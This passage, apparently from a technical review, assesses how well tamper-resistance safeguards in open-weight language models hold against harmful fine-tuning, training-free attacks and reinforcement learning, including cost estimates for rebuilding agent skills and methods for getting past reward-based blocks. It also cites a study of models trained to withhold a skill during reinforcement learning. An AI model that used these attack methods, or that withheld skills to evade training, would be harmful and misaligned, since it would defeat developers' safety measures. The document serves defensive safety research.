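Qi and colleagues changed the details of the attack, while Zloczower and colleagues changed only its length. Zloczower and colleagues built six defences on each of four chat models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through the examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. They also ran the same attack on the undefended models for comparison.

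A separate language model scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking. In all 72 runs, the average score was higher at the end than at release. The smallest increase was only 0.022, but the mean was 0.372. After three passes at the highest learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one, so the defences made almost no difference.

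Vaccine did particularly badly on Llama-2. At the highest rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while accuracy on general questions improved from 45.1 to 53.7 per cent. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of these defences did not delay the attack by much.

Each run in the study used a single seed and the same set of harmful examples. The six defences did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM, so the study did not directly test training against simulated attacks as long as TAR's. However, the attacker did not try to adapt to the defences. Someone who studied each defence and chose a method to suit it would presumably do better.

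### Attacks that need no training

A safeguard against fine-tuning is of little use if an attacker can get harmful answers without fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested the safeguards TAR and SEAM against two well-known attacks that need little compute and no gradient training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct protected with SEAM at first fulfilled at most 2 per cent of the harmful requests in each of three test sets. After the stronger attack, it fulfilled 73, 96 and 93 per cent, not far below the same model without a safeguard.

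TAR resisted better. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 5 to 26 per cent on the first set and from 4 to 62 per cent on the second. On the third it apparently rose only from 29 to 33 per cent, but that result is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 77 per cent for what seems to be the same attack. All these figures count a request as fulfilled if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With one variant chosen in advance, the rates on the three sets were 58, 84 and 8 per cent for SEAM, and 6, 30 and 40 per cent for TAR.

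TAR also lost more general knowledge. It scored 47.4 per cent on general-knowledge questions, against 63.0 for SEAM and 68.0 for the unprotected model, and a model that has lost a lot of knowledge can reveal less. On a small Gemma model, TAR's advantage almost disappeared, with 76 per cent of harmful requests succeeding, compared with 80 per cent for SEAM.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developer had built safety into its pretraining. Harmful responses from these two increased substantially without any change to their weights.

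These attacks work because the harmful knowledge is already in the model and the safeguard only stops the model from using it. Similarly, if a chat model picked up agent skills in mid-training and the developer has merely trained it to decline tool calls, an attacker might get the skills back without paying for any agentic training. Multiplying the cost of that training would then make no difference. These attacks cannot supply a skill that the model never had, which is one reason to leave out agent data instead of training the model to refuse.

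Developers can add these attacks to their simulations. In the paper on TAR and SEAM, doing so cut the success rate of the stronger attack on the Llama model from 99 to 65 per cent. On its own, this addition did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it held fine-tuning's success rate to 43.0 per cent, compared with 76.6 for the model with no safeguard and 50.4 for TAR alone. Using both therefore helps against fine-tuning, but the stronger attack still succeeded on 67.0 per cent of requests against the combination, which is a serious problem for a developer who can never recall the model.

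### A broad test with tuned attacks

The studies described so far each cover a few models and a few kinds of attack. *TamperBench* ran nine attacks against 21 open-weight models, five of them defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tuned each attack separately for each model over 40 trials. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general-knowledge score. The most damaging attack on every model scored above 0.74 on the same kind of 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that Zloczower and colleagues used.

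In preliminary tests, safeguards were no more durable in larger models. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, about the same as smaller models in the same families or higher. The tests covered safeguards that make a model refuse, but not models that lack the knowledge because their training data was filtered.

TAR was again a partial exception, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But even before any attack, it scored about 18 per cent on the general-knowledge test, against 45 for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from badly formatted answers and the rest from wrong ones. *TamperBench* sets the 90 per cent limit relative to each model's own starting score, so the attacker ended up with a TAR model that complied with harmful requests nearly as readily as the others but was much less able to carry them out.

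The paper also repeats Casper and colleagues' observation that, across the literature, developers often report safeguards that survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at best. Studies of single defences show that much of this gap arises because many of the original tests used only one seed, one learning rate or one kind of data.

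### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that an attack may make a model give harmful answers without leaving it useful. In some of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose only while general ability fell. With one defence, VAA, accuracy on Qwen3-8B dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent. *TamperBench* reports a similar loss when its limit on damage to the model was lifted, with one model's general-knowledge score falling from 59 to 18 per cent. Łucki and colleagues found attacks that made a model pick the right options in a multiple-choice test, though its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

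This reply is stronger for agents than for harmful answers. Someone who wants harmful text can use the damaged model for that and an intact copy for everything else, but an agent needs general competence at every step. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts, while one at 97 per cent succeeds in only 22. A safeguard that did slight but lasting damage to anyone's agentic training could therefore be very effective. But the *TamperBench* results show that a thorough search usually finds an attack that avoids the damage. CTRAP, which is designed to cause this kind of collapse, lost only seven points of accuracy on Zephyr while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

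One defence, VAA, did hold throughout a test on Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate and checkpoint. VAA uses the robust-basin template that failed elsewhere, so the sceptics' conclusion does not follow from the loss templates alone. But the VAA version of Zephyr scored only 42.5 per cent on general questions before the attack, compared with 66.4 per cent for the ordinary model, and VAA did not hold on the other three models. Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether VAA would have survived a longer attack on Zephyr.

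Defenders also reply that delay is valuable in itself. Tamirisa and colleagues claim only to increase the resources an attack requires, and Rosati and colleagues distinguish a determined attacker from someone who weakens a safeguard by accident while adapting the model. A before-and-after test measures little about delay. *TamperTest* therefore monitors a model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure, the tamper resistance integral, which scores a safeguard higher the longer it holds. This is a fairer way to compare safeguards whose developers promise to make attacks harder but don't promise permanent protection.

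Some safeguards do slow down a limited attacker. When *TamperBench* restricted the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The gain was smaller on the two Llama models. Every defended model scored at least 0.82 under the same attack at full strength.

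## Whether agent skills can be separated from general competence

Biology knowledge that had been hidden in a model came back within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, while the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained without that knowledge took longer to learn it. Supporters of filtering expect that a model trained without examples of agent runs will likewise be slow to become an agent. This only follows if a model has to learn agency from agent runs, as it has to learn biology from biology papers. If being able to code, plan and follow instructions is already enough to make a model an agent, leaving out the runs removes almost nothing, and fine-tuning would bring out agency about as fast as it brought back the hidden biology.

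A model can also lack a skill but learn it quickly, if it already has what it needs to learn the skill and good examples are easy to get. For a developer who wants to slow down people training the model into an agent, this is little better than a hidden skill.

### A thin layer or a skill of its own

According to one argument, agency is a thin layer because a good chat model can do each step of an agent's work when asked, and the scaffold and prompt supply the rest. To fix a bug, for example, an agent reads a report, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests and reads the error message. ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, needed little more than a prompt with a few worked examples to get a language model to alternate between written reasoning, actions and their results. This was before developers were training models on huge collections of agent runs. ReAct is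 still in use, and *Youtu-LLM* (2025) and *ZGCM-1* both used it to test their models on web research.

The opposing view is that individual steps are easy, and the hard part is choosing the next step after 40 others, some of which were mistakes. The best evidence is that models with similar coding ability can perform very differently as agents. *Youtu-LLM* describes a Tencent model with 1.96 billion weights that scored 95.9 per cent on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, against 95.4 for Qwen3-4B. It did worse on the harder LiveCodeBench, at 43.7 against 48.5. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in software projects, it resolved 17.7 per cent as an agent and Qwen3-4B only 5.7. *ZGCM-1*, a model with 7.39 billion weights, also trails Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, by 46.9 to 52.2. But when asked to find a described function inside a compiled program using analysis tools,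 it succeeded in 62 per cent of 50 cases and Qwen3-8B in 12 per cent.

So a model that codes well isn't necessarily a good agent. These comparisons are rough, though, because each team had trained its own model for agent work. The Youtu-LLM team also switched off the models' written reasoning for the SWE-bench test but not for the coding tests, which may have lowered Qwen's score more than Youtu-LLM's. And we can't tell from a large gap between two finished models how much training it would take to close it.

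### Leaving out only the agent runs

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, from NVIDIA, comes closest to isolating the effect of agent data. Its main ablation uses a base model with 30 billion weights, about three billion of them active for each token, whose pretraining text contained almost no agent interactions. The NVIDIA team compared three copies of this model. The first had 100 billion tokens of mid-training on code changes, whole repositories, logs, replayed pretraining text and agent runs, which made up about a tenth of the standard mixture. The second had mid-training without the agent runs, and the third had none. All three then had identical supervised fine-tuning on about 430,000 agent runs, for either 33 or 100 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Multilingual covers more programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line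 tasks.

| Mid-training | Fine-tuning tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 billion | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Without agent runs | 33 billion | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| With agent runs | 33 billion | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| None | 100 billion | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without agent runs | 100 billion | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With agent runs | 100 billion | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

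Including agent runs in mid-training raised scores after the longer fine-tuning by 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.5 on the multilingual version and 6.6 on Terminal-Bench. The NVIDIA team calls the runs essential, which is reasonable if the goal is the best possible agent. But the results are discouraging for a developer trying to prevent one, because a model trained on almost no agent runs before fine-tuning still solved 59.7 per cent of the Verified tasks, 94 per cent as many as the best-prepared model. Each comparison is a single run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise, especially on Terminal-Bench.

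The NVIDIA team also measured how well its base models predicted the decisive turns of successful agent runs, ignoring the formatting of tool calls. A version of the 30-billion-weight model without mid-training scored 0.171 bits per byte of text, and 500 billion tokens of mid-training lowered this to 0.140. This 18 per cent improvement is modest, but some uncertainty about an agent's next move is unavoidable, so mid-training may have achieved a larger share of the improvement that was possible. The team also found that measures like this one didn't reliably predict results after fine-tuning.

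Agency is still not a thin layer in the strict sense, because all three copies were fine-tuned on at least 33 billion tokens of agentic data. Agent skills may well need that much dedicated data. But an attacker has to do this training whether or not the developer excluded agent runs, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cost multiplier.

### Unfamiliar scaffolds and longer tasks

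The scores on SWE-bench Verified come from a single scaffold, OpenHands. When the NVIDIA team ran the models after the longer fine-tuning in five other scaffolds, the model without mid-training averaged 45.8 per cent, the one mid-trained without agent runs 47.8, and the one mid-trained with them 59.0. The gap between the two mid-trained models was 3.0 points in OpenHands and 11.2 in the other scaffolds. Early agent data seems to help a model use its skills in scaffolds it knows less well. Someone who needs an agent for only one product can build the training data around one scaffold, so the larger gap matters mostly to people who want an agent that works everywhere.

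Mid-training also appears to help more as tasks get longer. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the share of attempts that failed because they filled the model's 256,000-token context fell from 4.1 per cent without mid-training to 0.6 per cent after 500 billion tokens of it. With a 120-billion-weight model, 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of long tasks written from scratch, from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent. Both comparisons used the full mixture, so ordinary code and repositories may account for much of the improvement.

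*Youtu-LLM* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* report scores with and without a late training stage that contained agent data. BFCL tests whether a model makes correct tool calls, and τ²-Bench tests whether it can use tools to help a simulated user in a conversation. The Youtu-LLM figures are for BFCL's third version.

| Benchmark | Youtu-LLM without | Youtu-LLM with | AliceAI without | AliceAI with |
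|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 59.3 | 58.0 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 12.5 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.4 | 17.7 | 31.0 | 54.2 |

Tool-call accuracy barely changed in either model, while success at resolving software issues rose by 43 per cent in one and 75 per cent in the other. This fits the idea that it is easy to teach a model the tool-call format later, but harder to teach it how to act over a long run.

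But neither comparison isolates the effect of training on agent runs. Yandex trained AliceAI, which has 80 billion weights, about three billion of them active, on reasoning and agent data in the same stage. Youtu-LLM's mid-training stage used 340 billion tokens, about 60 per cent of them agentic. Its developers also defined agentic data broadly. Of their 200 billion tokens of trajectories, 45 billion were general reasoning or worked mathematics, often rewritten as a sequence of planning, acting and reflecting. A filter that used their definition would remove a lot of ordinary reasoning. Both versions of Youtu-LLM also had agent data in supervised fine-tuning, so even the version without mid-training was trained on some.

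*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* also reports that a base model trained without agent data learned less stably under reinforcement learning and reached a lower level than one trained with it, even though both had the same initial fine-tuning. This could be the most important result for the defender, since it suggests a lasting handicap and not just a delay. But the report gives no scores or curves, so readers can't tell how large the handicap was or whether longer training would have removed it.

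The NVIDIA team ran a short version of the same comparison, with 20 updates of reinforcement learning. The model with mid-training went from 63.2 to 63.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and the one without went from 61.2 to 60.4, so the gap hardly changed. The model without mid-training broke the required output format in only 0.34 per cent of its attempts, though that was about ten times the other model's rate. Twenty updates are far too few to show how either model would perform after longer training.

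A result from *Youtu-LLM* hints at where the limit might be. Given eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, the version without agentic mid-training solved 26.2 per cent of tasks at least once, and the version with it solved 33.4 per cent. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to do reliably what it can already do occasionally, the weaker version could roughly double its single-attempt score of 12.4 per cent and still end up below the stronger one. Nobody has tested this by training both versions until they stop improving.

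### Turning a gap in scores into a cost

All these experiments give two models the same training and compare their scores. The cost multiplier requires the reverse, which is to fix the score and compare the training needed to reach it. A learning curve can convert one into the other. Suppose the score S rises with the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning tokens T:

S = a + b · ln T.

If the model without agent data is Δ points behind after equal training, it needs

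exp(Δ/b)

times as many tokens to catch up. The logarithm is a reasonable first guess, because the Youtu-LLM team saw roughly that trend during agentic mid-training.

In the NVIDIA table, the model mid-trained without agent runs gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified between 33 and 100 billion tokens, so b is about 4.0. Closing the remaining three-point gap would take about 2.1 times as much fine-tuning. The model with no mid-training would need about five times as much, because its curve is flatter and its gap is larger. The two models would need 1.6 and 1.4 times as much, respectively, to reach the lower score of 57.9 per cent, which the best-prepared model achieved after 33 billion tokens. So the multiplier rises with the quality of the agent the attacker wants.

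These estimates are uncertain because they rest on differences not much bigger than the noise, and the higher ones come from extending the curves beyond the data. The NVIDIA team considered 100 billion tokens close to saturation in its runs. If that is right, more fine-tuning of the same kind might never close the gap. Very long fine-tuning can also reduce the gains from later reinforcement learning, according to both the team's own experience and research cited in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*.

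But an attacker could train the model on the missing agent runs instead of doing more of the same fine-tuning. These runs make up a tenth of the mixture, or about ten billion tokens. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, training the 30-billion-weight model on them would take about 125 GPU-hours and cost roughly $310. Repeating the whole 100-billion-token stage would take about 1,250 GPU-hours and cost $3,100, as much as the longer fine-tuning. The multiplier on the imitation stage would then be between 1.1 and 2. Including reinforcement learning in the budget would bring it closer to 1, unless the missing data also made that stage longer.

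This calculation assumes that agent data works as well when the attacker adds it as when the developer does. That is quite plausible for a released base model, because NVIDIA's mid-training starts from a finished base model, and an attacker who downloads one can start from the same point. Releasing only a chat model makes this harder, because the attacker would be adding the data after post-training and might have to repeat some of the instruction tuning.

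The larger NVIDIA model provides a rough test of whether agentic training can wait until the base model is finished. With no mid-training and 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, it scored 11.7 per cent on DeepSWE and 72.9 on SWE-bench Verified. With 65 billion tokens of mid-training and 33 billion of fine-tuning, it scored 10.4 and 71.9. The two versions used almost the same number of tokens in total, and their scores are also close, since DeepSWE results vary by about two points between runs. At this level of training, leaving all the agentic training until after the base model was finished did not visibly lower the scores. The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning alone would reach the 15.7 per cent that the model scored on DeepSWE with 280 billion tokens of mid-training and 100 billion of fine-tuning.

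Only one project seems to have directly measured how much training it takes to catch up. According to the summary in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, the Kimi-Dev team mid-trained a model on about 150 billion tokens of code changes, commit histories and synthetic agent interactions. The model then needed far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the raw base model to reach the same agent performance. This is evidence for a multiplier above 1, but much of the mid-training data was ordinary software development, which a developer releasing a good coding model would want to keep. A fair comparison would also count the mid-training itself. A later project, daVinci-Dev, matched Kimi-Dev's performance with fewer than half as many tokens, so the amount of training needed to restore the skill is also falling as methods improve.

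### What an attacker can download or make

Public collections already contain much of the agent data that a filter would leave out. TOUCAN has 1.5 million tool-use runs, compared with about a million runs in NVIDIA's corpus. These totals can mislead, because developers already have plenty of the kind of run that TOUCAN supplies. The NVIDIA team even cut back its general tool-use data to give more weight to software engineering. Long runs are scarcer. In an early version of NVIDIA's corpus, 38 per cent of the runs had five or fewer model turns, and only 14 per cent had more than 50. If leaving out agent data works anywhere, it should work for long tasks, where an attacker would find the fewest ready-made examples.

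*ZGCM-1* releases its training data and recipes as well as its weights, and these show that a small share of agent data can be enough for some tasks. Agent runs made up 3.5 per cent of the model's 4.9 million fine-tuning examples, or about 174,000, and between 1.5 and 3.3 per cent of the data at the start and end of mid-training. The model scored 63.1 per cent on WebWalkerQA and 19.4 on BrowseComp, two tests of web research. Qwen3-235B, a far larger open model, has published scores of 59.6 and 2.3 when using tools. *ZGCM-1* describes its model's completion rates on long software projects and terminal tasks as modest. Public data can therefore already produce a good search agent, but there is less evidence that it can produce an agent capable of working through a large software project.

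An attacker with access to a strong teacher model can also generate training data, using the same method Yandex used for AliceAI. The Yandex team turned 10,000 synthetic questions into about a billion tokens of search runs, and adding them during pretraining raised the score on a web-research test by about three points. The team generated another seven billion tokens in artificial environments with automated grading. It found that covering more domains helped more than adding similar tasks in the same domains.

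A mistake in the training method can hurt a model's performance as an agent more than missing data does. In an early NVIDIA experiment, a model trained to predict both the agent's actions and the tools' responses scored 27.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained only on the actions scored 37.8 per cent. This 10.3-point gap is more than three times the gap from leaving agent runs out of the training data. An inexperienced attacker could easily make such a mistake, but published reports now describe which mistakes to avoid.

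### Why a missing skill differs from missing facts

If a developer trains a model on agent runs and then tries to suppress the skills it learned, they will probably come back quickly. This isn't certain, because the unlearning experiments mostly tested knowledge, but nothing suggests that agent skills would be harder to recover than knowledge of biology. Training on ten harmless examples might not be enough to recover performance on long tasks, which require the model to act well over many steps rather than just pick the right answer, but the attacker would still start with most of the skill in place.

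The failure of unlearning provides very little evidence about models that were never trained on agent data, so it doesn't show that filtering out that data must fail too. Such a model can read code, plan and follow instructions, but it has no practised way of combining these skills that ten examples could uncover.

The success of the biology filter is also not a good reason to expect the same result for agent skills. Teaching a model unrelated facts takes data on each one, but practice at a skill transfers between tasks. An agent that learns to recover from a failed test in one repository will probably do better in others, so an attacker doesn't need examples of every task. However, a habit such as checking earlier assumptions may take many long runs and a lot of feedback to teach, while a single sentence can teach a fact. The NVIDIA results suggest that transfer matters more than this difficulty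 for ordinary software issues, but there is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of tasks lasting hundreds of steps.

*ZGCM-1* adds a reason to doubt that anyone can prevent a model from becoming an agent by removing the general abilities that agents depend on. Its developers found that fine-tuning on agent data alone produced worse agents, and that mixing general and agent examples throughout worked better than teaching the general material first. They attribute this to agents' need for reasoning and close attention to instructions, though the report gives no scores for the comparison. A safeguard that weakened those abilities enough to hold back an agent would probably also make the model worse at chat. An attacker has to start after the general training, but can mix in ordinary instruction data, which is cheap and plentiful.

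On this evidence, a good coding model trained without agent data most likely lacks the skill of acting as an agent but has nearly all the prerequisites for it. The skill isn't merely hidden, because teaching it takes billions of tokens. But the attacker would have supplied most of those tokens anyway, so leaving agent runs out of the released model's training data adds fairly little to the training the attacker has to do.

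### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would start with three copies of a base model whose pretraining text contains almost no agent runs. The first would get mid-training that includes agent runs, and the second would get the same amount of training with ordinary code and text in place of the runs. The third would be trained like the first and then put through an unlearning method aimed at the agent runs. Researchers would check that all three were equally good at chat and single-answer coding, because otherwise a difference in how well they worked as agents might only reflect a difference in general ability.

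They would then train each copy by imitation and reinforcement learning until the second and third matched the scores of the first. At several levels of performance, they would measure how many times as many GPU-hours and agent runs the second and third copies needed as the first. Each copy would need several random seeds and its own search over learning rates and data mixtures, including mixtures that put the missing runs back. Some tests should use unfamiliar scaffolds and tasks of more than 100 steps, where the existing gaps are largest or least well measured.

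If the unlearned copy caught up almost at once and the filtered copy needed many billions of tokens, that would suggest developers can keep agent skills out of a model by filtering its training data but can't suppress them afterwards by unlearning. If the filtered copy needed only about as much data as it had missed, the delay would matter less the longer the attacker trained. The best result for the defender would be a gap that remained after gains from reinforcement learning had levelled off, and the AliceAI report gives some reason to look for one.

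With a model the size of NVIDIA's smaller one, 100 billion tokens of mid-training and 100 billion of fine-tuning would take about 2,500 GPU-hours per copy, or $6,250, excluding reinforcement learning and the extra compute for long inputs. The NVIDIA team has already trained one model with agent runs in mid-training and a weaker one without them, stopping both after the same amount of fine-tuning. Training the weaker model further until it reached 63.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, or clearly stopped improving, would give the first direct estimate of how much extra training an attacker would need to make up for the missing agent data.

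## Whether safeguards hold against reinforcement learning

Most comparisons of models with and without agent data stop after imitation learning, as do most tests of safeguards. But reinforcement learning took most of the GPU-hours in the *Glasseek* budget. At that stage the model produces its own training data, so the attacker no longer needs example answers, only tasks and a way to score attempts. This also gives the developer a chance to block the training, because a model that never succeeds at a task produces nothing worth reinforcing.

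### Learning from a group of attempts

A widely used method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task, the model makes G separate attempts, and a checker gives each one a reward. For a coding agent, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The advantage of attempt i compares its reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

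where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the formula to whole runs in which a model uses tools to solve maths problems.

If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. The update pushes the model strongly towards the one run that worked. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. That penalty still applies when the advantages are zero, but it can't teach the model the task.

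Switching from GRPO to a similar algorithm doesn't help when a model never completes a task correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such a task contributes no gradient under GRPO or three alternatives. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem for models learning to call tools.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

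1 − (1 − p)^G.

The table gives this chance for two group sizes. The last column gives the expected number of successes in 12,800 attempts, the total number of attempts in the *Glasseek* recipe.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 16 with a success | Successes in 12,800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | about 1 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 128 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 640 |

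At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, nearly all the computing goes into groups of attempts from which the model learns nothing. With groups of 16 attempts, raising the rate to 5 per cent makes useful groups about 350 times as common. A safeguard that keeps early success very rare could therefore block reinforcement learning even if the weights are no harder to change.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so an average success rate can mislead. A model that always solves 5 per cent of its tasks and never solves the others averages 5 per cent, but none of its groups contains both successes and failures. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance during training. Some of this correlation is expected, since a weaker model fails more often anyway.

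### Getting the first successes

The crudest way past the block is to keep trying. If 0.01 per cent of attempts succeed, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, almost as many as in the whole *Glasseek* run. That requires a lot of compute when each attempt is a long agent run, but attackers have other options that require less.

One way to train a model that never earns a reward is to start with easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a model with 1.5 billion weights a star-shaped network of ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to a chosen end point. The model never found the path. Four reinforcement learning methods, including three designed to reward useful intermediate steps or encourage more varied attempts, failed to teach it to do so. All four worked on a smaller network,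 where the model already succeeded about 20 per cent of the time before training.

Prakash and Buvanesh then used networks with five branches of five points for half the training tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning now taught the model to solve the large networks too. Two other kinds of easy task didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and with branches of two points it learned to look up the answer without searching. The easier tasks have to exercise the same skill as the hard ones. Someone training a coding agent could begin with bugs that can be fixed in one file, then move on to larger repairs.

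Partial credit can also get learning started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-weight model never wrote a program that passed every test for a family of puzzles, and ordinary GRPO stalled. With credit for partial success, the model began to improve while fewer than 1 per cent of its programs passed every test. A test suite can give this credit even when no attempt fully succeeds. The intermediate rewards that Prakash and Buvanesh tried were less useful because they depended on how often partly finished attempts went on to succeed, and at first none did.

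The usual remedy when a model never succeeds by itself is to train it first to imitate some successful runs. This is also the remedy most damaging to this kind of safeguard, because imitation doesn't depend on the model's own successes and its training signal is strongest where the model assigns the right action a very low probability. Prakash and Buvanesh mention imitation at the outset but exclude it so that they can study the other methods. *S-GRPO* (2026) mixes it into the reinforcement learning of models that handle images, to address the same problem.

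Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to withhold a skill continued to do so under reinforcement learning, but lost that resistance after 10 to 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Agent developers already start with this kind of imitation training, so an attacker may get past the safeguard without adding a stage. A safeguard that doubled the length of the imitation stage but had no effect afterwards would add only 14 per cent to the *Glasseek* budget.

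A safeguard that partly survives imitation would be more useful. If it left the success rate at 1 per cent instead of 5, groups of eight attempts would contain a success less than a quarter as often, so the attacker would need over four times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups. The difference would shrink as the success rate rose, so most of the extra attempts would come early in the run.

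### A safeguard built against reinforcement learning

Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, present what they call the first effective defence against harmful reinforcement learning. They first compare this attack with imitation. Their reinforcement learning attacker uses 4,000 harmful questions without answers and a small model that scores how harmful each response is. Attacking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took about 50 minutes on two GPUs. The attacked model gave unsafe answers to 78.6 per cent of the questions in StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, while its accuracy on school maths went from 89.4 to 89.2 per cent. Imitation at a commonly used learning rate produced 65.5 per cent unsafe answers and cut maths accuracy to 33.2 per cent. The defenders' argument that an attacked model is harmful but no longer competent is therefore much weaker against reinforcement learning.

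Their defence, TokenBuncher, lowers the entropy of the model's responses to harmful questions. Entropy at one step is

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v),

summed over every possible next token v. TAR raises entropy in the attacked copy, whereas TokenBuncher lowers it in the released model. If the model answers a harmful question with the same refusal every time, all the attempts in a group get the same score and the attacker's training stalls. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient for the attacker's objective is at most

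C · √H̄,

where H̄ is the average entropy and C is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and the model. Because of the square root, cutting entropy by a factor of 100 lowers this limit by only a factor of ten. The proof also assumes that the model is still close to its original behaviour, so it covers the start of an attack better than a long one.

Minimising entropy directly on a set of harmful questions did not carry over well to unfamiliar ones, so after an attack the 7-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe answers to 42.5 per cent of StrongREJECT questions. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too. Lower entropy on 10,000 harmful questions increases the model's reward, while departing from its original behaviour on 800 ordinary questions reduces it.

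The second part of TokenBuncher protects the model if an attacker breaks its refusal habit. When a refusal token has nearly all the probability, the other tokens are very unlikely but keep their ranking, so a harmful continuation may still rank near the top. If an attack then lowers the refusal token's probability, the harmful token becomes the most likely. TokenBuncher scrambles the ranking by training the model towards a target that puts 99 per cent of the probability on its preferred token and spreads the other 1 per cent randomly over the rest. The random tokens are so unlikely that they have almost no effect on normal refusals. But an attack that moves probability away from the refusal also makes the random tokens more likely, and the output turns into nonsense.

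Feng and colleagues tested three main models with three to eight billion weights against four reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++). They report that TokenBuncher reduced harmfulness by 52.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for RepNoise and 10.1 per cent for CTRAP. Their detailed results suggest a wider gap between TokenBuncher and the other two defences. On average across the three models, four algorithms and two sets of harmful requests, about 63 per cent of answers after attack were unsafe with no defence, 62 per cent with RepNoise, 55 per cent with CTRAP and under 1 per cent with TokenBuncher.

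The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after a GRPO attack, and its maths accuracy before the attack. HarmBench is the other set of harmful requests. The weapons questions are WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues rewrote to state a malicious purpose. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Weapons questions correct | Maths before attack |
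|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 78.6 | 65.4 | 89.4 |
| RepNoise | 48.5 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 77.0 |
| CTRAP | 34.5 | 68.7 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Booster | 38.3 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 |
| SEAM | 42.5 | 71.9 | 53.3 | 36.4 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 87.6 |

The other defences stopped working within 50 updates. This is the best direct evidence that safeguards built against imitation don't work against reinforcement learning, although it comes from the developers of a rival method, who used each defence's default settings. The model with SEAM scored 36.4 per cent in maths before any attack, so a better-tuned version of SEAM might have done better. TokenBuncher also held on a 14-billion-weight model and, less completely, on a reasoning model, where about 12 per cent of answers were unsafe both before and after the attack.

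The protected model could still learn from ordinary training. It improved at maths through reinforcement learning and at a number puzzle through imitation, both at about the same pace as the original. Under a later attack, these fine-tuned models still gave unsafe answers less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Attacks that adapt to TokenBuncher

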